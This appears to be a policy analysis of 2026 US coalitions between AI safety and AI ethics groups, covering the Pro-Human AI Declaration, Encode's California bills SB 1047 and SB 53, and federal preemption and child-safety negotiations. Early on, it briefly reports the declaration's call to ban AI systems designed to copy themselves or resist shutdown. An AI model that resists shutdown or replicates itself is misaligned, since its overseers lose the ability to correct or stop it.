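In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a secret meeting of about 90 people at a New Orleans Marriott. Participants didn't know beforehand who else was coming. Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) that they included church leaders, union representatives, progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, and supporters of Donald Trump. On 4 March the institute published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles.

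The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They want off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. They also want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and to label AI content that people could mistake for human work. They combine both concerns in one principle, which calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

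The 33 principles are much stricter on catastrophic risk than AI 2030, which set no limit on how capable AI may become, but they are far weaker on discrimination. None mentions bias, race, policing or hiring, though some support privacy, liberty and trustworthy AI in general terms. Leaving out discrimination probably made it easier for both Steve Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America to sign, and a similar omission may have made it easier for Encode's allies to sign that autumn.

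The endorsers are varied. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the institute. According to Nguyen, at least 94% of those at the meeting approved every position. But participants told her that Tegmark had invited them, and people who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are likely to agree that AI is dangerous.

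The signatories' agreement was also fairly loose. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the meeting's web page, says they agree with the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute said in a note to its endorsement that some provisions on liability and competition, two subjects on which a legislature would have to be precise, would need more work before they became policy.

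### Which ethics organisations signed

Meredith Whittaker's signature is the best evidence in the declaration that the divide has eased. She had criticized extinction warnings, but in 2026 she endorsed a text whose first section is about keeping control of AI and avoiding a race to superintelligence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and human rights, and TechEquity also signed.

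As of May 2026, the declaration's list of endorsers didn't include many of the best-known organisations on the ethics and civil liberties side, such as the AI Now Institute, Gebru's institute DAIR, EFF, the ACLU and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Mitchell and Wiley had signed AI 2030 but weren't on the list, whereas Bengio, Russell, Acemoglu and Tang signed both AI 2030 and the declaration. The institute that announced the declaration also issued a separate statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Robinson did sign, according to a notice beneath the announcement (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

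The meeting's page lists staff from the ACLU and EPIC among the participants, so at least some people from these organisations were willing to talk, although neither organisation is among the endorsers. The conservative Heritage Foundation also had staff on the list and didn't endorse, so the missing endorsements don't necessarily mean that the ethics side walked out. Large organisations have many reasons not to sign things, including legal concerns, and no reason for any of these absences is on record.

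The declaration may have brought AI safety closer to unions, churches and parents than to AI ethics researchers. That is a useful political achievement, but it does not settle the argument of 2023, since a teachers' union, for example, had never quarrelled with the Future of Life Institute.

### What youth groups had to do with it

Youth groups took part in the declaration. The participants listed for New Orleans include Adam Billen of Encode, who co-wrote AI 2030 with four others, and Alison Rice of Design It For Us. They also include Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which organises students on 55 high school and college campuses. All three organisations and Revanur endorsed the declaration.

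None of this shows that they caused the convergence. The institute chose the guests, wrote the preamble, and had already held a trial meeting in Manhattan. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, is the only outside contributor whose work on the draft Nguyen describes, and she couldn't attend. Her union already had its own guardrails for AI in schools, and she said it and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union joined because legislators find it easier to ignore one union than several unions allied with churches.

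The public mood had also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributes the new opening for AI safety advocates to a surge of populist anger in both parties at AI companies. The institute had money to build on that anger, and Hardin reports that it planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign that was already running in five states.

The institute's break with the industry may matter most for relations with the AI ethics camp. In 2017 it published 23 principles for AI research, whose endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and representatives of Google. In 2026 it deliberately invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests always dominated such meetings. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder, said that the institute's former colleagues now ran major corporations and put competition and shareholders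 ahead of safety, and that the Trump administration wanted to keep them unrestrained.

Gebru and her co-authors had said much the same about companies in their 2023 response to the institute's pause letter. Critics who distrusted the institute because of the people it associated with now have less reason to. Encode had worked with the institute since the October 2023 licensing letter and may have made it seem more approachable, but the executives did more to change the institute's view of them than any student group could have.

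Public attacks haven't stopped, as Gebru's and Kayser-Bril's criticisms in 2026 show, but both critics were mainly attacking company executives, whom the institute had left off its guest list. Nobody seems to have counted such attacks over the years, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection leaves out social media, where much of the arguing takes place.

The two sides can share an opponent without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Whittaker could support a ban on superintelligence because it would restrain the companies that say they are building it, without believing they can build it.

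## What combined coalitions won and gave up in law

Supporting a bill demands more of an organisation than signing a declaration. Bills take months of bargaining, and at some point a legislator or governor asks supporters which clauses they could give up. Encode has done this twice in California. Since 2025 it has also had to decide several times what it would accept from Congress in return for states losing their power to pass AI laws.

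### Two bills in California

In California, an outside group can co-sponsor a bill and take part in negotiations over its text. Encode co-sponsored both of Senator Scott Wiener's bills on frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that for SB 1047, Encode put a lot of work into recruiting labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support.

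SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk from the largest models. Actors afraid of voice cloning and unions afraid of job losses would have gained little from it directly, so their support is good evidence that people with present-day worries will campaign for a law about catastrophic risk. They may have wanted any law that limited AI companies, as Whittaker may have when she signed the Pro-Human declaration.

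The campaign got the bill through the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a commission of experts, whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. Revanur thinks the first campaign made the second easier by getting legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models. She also acknowledges that state politicians had grown more nervous about AI in the meantime.

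SB 53 was much weaker than the earlier bill. It left out the kill switches and some of the deployment restrictions, and the sponsors had to give up third-party audits in negotiations, though Revanur had considered them central. The sponsors kept coverage of models that companies use only internally. Employees can report dangers from these models to the state through a secure channel, and Revanur says the industry wanted this part removed.

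She credits that success to involving people who knew AI safety well. If she's right, the unions and actors probably had little to do with it, because a model used only inside the company isn't being used to clone their voices. There is also no sign that they fought for the audits. Their influence is clearest in the bill that failed.

Combining the two concerns did no visible damage either, despite the dilution claim. In Revanur's account, the pressure to weaken SB 53 came from the industry and from the need for Newsom's signature. As a co-sponsor, Revanur isn't a neutral witness, but a coalition only of people who fear extinction would have faced the same lobbyists and governor.

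Encode learned from the veto to be careful about timing. Even the word "liability" had provoked fierce opposition to SB 1047, so the group now tries to make compulsory for everyone what a few companies already do voluntarily. Laws of this kind can pass, but they require little at first. Revanur concedes that many companies were already writing safety plans before SB 53 required them. She values the law more because it gives California the capacity to act quickly if the federal government doesn't.

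The Illinois legislature approved the missing audit requirement the day before Revanur's interview. OpenAI, which had opposed the audits in California, backed the Illinois bill. Revanur thinks states go further after seeing another governor get credit for signing an AI law.

### One law for each fear

Encode's earlier work in Congress followed a different pattern. With Americans for Responsible Innovation, it led more than 30 organisations in support of two bills on sexual deepfakes. According to Encode, the group included the victims' organisation RAINN, the conservative American Principles Project and a software industry association. The Take It Down Act, which is now law, made it a crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. The Senate passed it for a second time in January 2026, but Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators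 still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the House still hadn't taken it up in November.

Encode brought together former defence officials, arms control experts and AI safety researchers to support a provision on nuclear weapons in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The provision allows AI in early warning systems but requires that humans decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Encode says it helped develop key parts of the text.

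AI 2030 had called for action on deepfakes and on autonomous weapons in the same document. In Congress, Encode pursued the two through separate coalitions, so abuse survivors didn't have to take a position on nuclear command, nor former officials on fake nudes. This was a sensible way to avoid diluting either campaign, but neither success shows whether one group would keep supporting the other after being offered a deal of its own.

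### A shared opponent

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws by adding a ten-year ban on enforcing them to a budget bill. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that it led 77 organisations in opposing the ban, together with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and another children's group.

The Senate then considered a version of the ban that applied to states accepting new federal money for AI infrastructure. Samara Gorton, a high school student and member of Design It For Us, attacked it in Common Sense Media's *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*. She wrote about girls whose classmates had made fake nudes of them and a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after "falling in love" with a chatbot. She argued that the dangers of AI were not "some prophecy for tomorrow". Some of her allies at Encode were worried about future dangers, but they all wanted senators to vote the same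 way. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, a result that the petition *Protect state AI safety laws from federal interference* cites approvingly.

Supporters of preemption tried again with a defence spending bill. This time more than 250 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the software maker Mozilla, signed a letter against them (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*). In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter that the Institute for Family Studies and several bereaved parents' foundations signed alongside Oxfam America, Encode and the Future of Life Institute.

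These letters support Revanur's point about a common enemy. A composer can object because of voice cloning and a safety researcher because of bioweapons, and neither has to accept the other's reason. But to write a bill together, they would have to agree on definitions, penalties, and which clause to give up first.

Very different groups sometimes agree on a proposal. The Young People's Alliance joined conservative and consumer groups, including American Compass, the Family Policy Alliance and Public Citizen, in asking for humanlike chatbots to be available only to adults. They also wanted families to be able to sue, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*. But the proposal covers only one kind of product and one age group, so the groups did not have to agree on what to do about frontier models.

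### What the White House exempted

The obvious way to split the opposition is to spare state laws that protect children and override the rest. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seemed to do this by calling for a national framework that would not preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which followed in March, proposes a narrower exemption. Congress would spare states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. It would also stop states from regulating "AI development" at all.

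The difficulty is the phrase "generally applicable". Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, points out that lawyers sometimes use it for laws that cover a subject without targeting it. A ban on abuse images, for example, covers AI only because it covers every way of making them. A law about children's chatbots targets AI, so on this reading Congress could override it. The table applies the framework to several state laws, mostly following Kraus's analysis.

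| State law | Likely result under the framework |
|---|---|
| Bans on child sexual abuse material | Kept |
| Chatbot laws written to protect children | Unclear, and open to preemption on the narrow reading |
| SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework | Probably preempted as regulation of AI development |
| SB 53's requirement to report safety incidents | A less likely target |
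| Colorado's duties for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending | Probably preempted as a burden on lawful activity |
| Rules on a state's own use of AI, for instance by police | Kept |

The exemption in the last row would cover Encode's first cause, since a state could probably still forbid its own courts to use bail algorithms. But if Congress followed the framework closely, a state could not require a private employer to assess its hiring software for bias. The exemption would therefore treat some present harms differently from others and from catastrophic risk.

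State legislators responded to the promise of an exemption before Congress had passed a law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted rules on companion chatbots, while the threat of preemption had discouraged other state efforts to regulate AI. The administration therefore got part of what it wanted without any member of the coalition changing sides.

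### Two offers, one for each half

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress made the coalition two offers. One gave something to people who fear catastrophe, and the other gave something to parents and performers. Both would have taken some power from the states.

The first came from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the 2025 ban, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House effort for preemption. On 21 May, before the two had released a text, 47 organisations asked Trahan to withdraw and to say publicly that she would not support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. The signatories of the letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), included Encode, Design It For Us, the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the Society of Composers & Lyricists.

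The draft appeared two weeks later. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft.

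Encode had already rejected a draft federal bill that would have imposed audits on the leading companies nationwide, even though it had lost audits in Sacramento the year before. This is the best evidence that the group will give something up to keep its allies, though the bill had flaws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Encode could also reasonably prefer existing laws in California and New York to a draft that might never pass.

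The wording of the May letter gives more support to the dilution claim. The signatories named a Massachusetts law on deepfake pornography and the states' design codes for children as laws under threat. They defended SB 53 without naming it or giving Trahan a reason to want it, and they didn't mention catastrophic risk, although the talks concerned frontier models and two signatories had worked on that subject for years.

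Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was working on the second offer. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House would get preemption of some state AI laws and in return support three things:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes a *duty of care*, an obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from features such as endless scroll
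- the NO FAKES Act, which protects people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness
- age verification

The package suited bereaved mothers and Nashville singers very well. But Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported two weeks later that children's groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws. One advocate who had worked on the children's bill feared that the package would override states' child-safety laws. The same advocate noticed that Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition, and told The Daily Signal, in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, that any version Meta could accept was probably one to avoid.

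The advocates quoted objected to the deal on behalf of children, and none refused it because it would leave frontier models unregulated. The coalition held, but the offer gave parents their own reasons to distrust it, so it didn't test their loyalty to Encode's other cause, regulating frontier models. An earlier draft by Blackburn would have kept any state law that protected children better than the federal one. Congress could make an offer that is harder for parents to refuse by combining that clause with a strong duty of care and asking only for the end of SB 53.

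The House gave parents another reason for distrust by passing a weaker children's package at the end of June. The vote was overwhelming, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), but the House committee's compromise, the KIDS Act, had no duty of care. State attorneys general warned that the act would broadly preempt state laws, according to their association, NAAG. Several senators called the House package "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

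Revanur's claim that the other side had failed to align any coalition at all was slightly unfair. In January 2026 a group of organisations jointly asked Congress for temporary preemption, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Supporters of preemption agreed on the goal but not on what to concede for it. The James Madison Institute, which also wants relief from state AI rules, urged the administration to refuse Blackburn's trade because it thought her children's bills would restrict free speech. Supporters were trying to write a shared bill, which is harder than opposing one, and Encode's coalition might do no better at it.

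### Where preemption stood in December 2026

By September, senators were discussing a third offer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

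A power to block releases goes well beyond anything in SB 53. Revanur had told 80,000 Hours that opponents of preemption would negotiate only for something stronger than the existing state laws, which implies that they would accept some terms. The May letter, which Encode signed, had named none. In the coalition letter of 16 September, days after news of the talks, Encode and its allies again asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. If the senators produce a strong text, Encode may have to choose between that position and the best protection against catastrophe it has been offered.

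The talks also produced an example of the two concerns competing. Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, for the weeks before the August recess. He cancelled it, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety. He may have had other reasons, but by his own account he gave the committee's time to a present harm instead of catastrophic risk.

None of these trades had become law by the end of November. Mollenkamp reported that senators had added a bill expanding victims' right to sue platforms over child sexual exploitation to their version of the annual defence act, and hoped to pass it before the session ended. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting every federal move towards preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So SB 53 and the laws on children's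 chatbots survived. But the United States still had no federal audits of frontier models, partly because of the coalition's refusals.

### Child safety as a route to wider rules

If parents are the coalition's most persuasive members, campaigners might do better to start with a child safety law and extend it. Transformer argues for this approach because a company that must test its product for all harms before children use it might also find that the product helps people make weapons or resists control. Brundage would prefer to start with federal rules that require transparency and audits from frontier companies and treat harm to children as one of several risks.

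The first approach has already shown one limit in California, where the popularity of protecting children did not save safety audits, the provision that would have been most useful for frontier models. Common Sense Media had wanted AB 1064, a children's bill, to include the audits. Legislators weakened the bill, but Newsom still vetoed it in 2025, objecting that it could lead to a total ban on minors using the products. SB 53 lost its audits the same year.

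The Future of Life Institute has tried to restore that clause. In July 2026 it offered states a model bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act*. Chatbots that minors can use would have to pass a test before public release, and the state would assign the outside evaluator so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Companies would have a duty of care towards young users and could not train models on their conversations. The attorney general, a state agency and injured families could all sue companies.

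Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit blames a Character.AI chatbot for the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, has endorsed the bill. The case led Encode to demand stronger safeguards for young users.

This is similar in form to the licence that the institute and Encode Justice requested in 2023. General-purpose assistants that minors can use would also have to pass its tests, so the bill could apply to the companies that build frontier models. It would provide a state with evaluators and the legal power to keep a product off the market, and a later legislature could add biological weapons to the list of tests.

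That would be a large addition. The evaluator would examine mental health, data practices, age-appropriate design, and financial and sexual exploitation, none of which would reveal whether a model can help a novice make a virus. The test also comes before public release, whereas the clause Encode fought hardest to keep in SB 53 concerns models that companies never release. And a company might avoid the test by verifying ages and excluding minors.

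Age checks could also divide Encode from its allies. Encode reviews children's bills for their effect on free speech, which Revanur says the group values as much as child safety. A rule that makes adults prove their age before they can use a chatbot is an obvious candidate for that review. The review hasn't kept Encode from supporting strong bills. In March 2026 it joined parents' groups in rejecting a House children's bill, HR 7757, as too weak. In a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), the groups pointed to a stronger bill that the Senate had passed with 91 votes. But if a future trade included strict age verification, Encode might refuse it because of free speech while the parents accepted it.

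Companies can use the same cause. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked organisers at several children's groups to endorse a set of policies. Wilkins, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and that the requests didn't mention the company. At least two groups withdrew their support after they found out.

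The proposals closely resembled a California measure that OpenAI had co-signed and that would have protected AI companies from liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill, by contrast, would let families sue. A parent who saw only the two titles could easily support both, and a legislator could pass the weaker one and tell parents the problem was solved. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, declined to join the coalition once he learned who was behind it. He said he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children.
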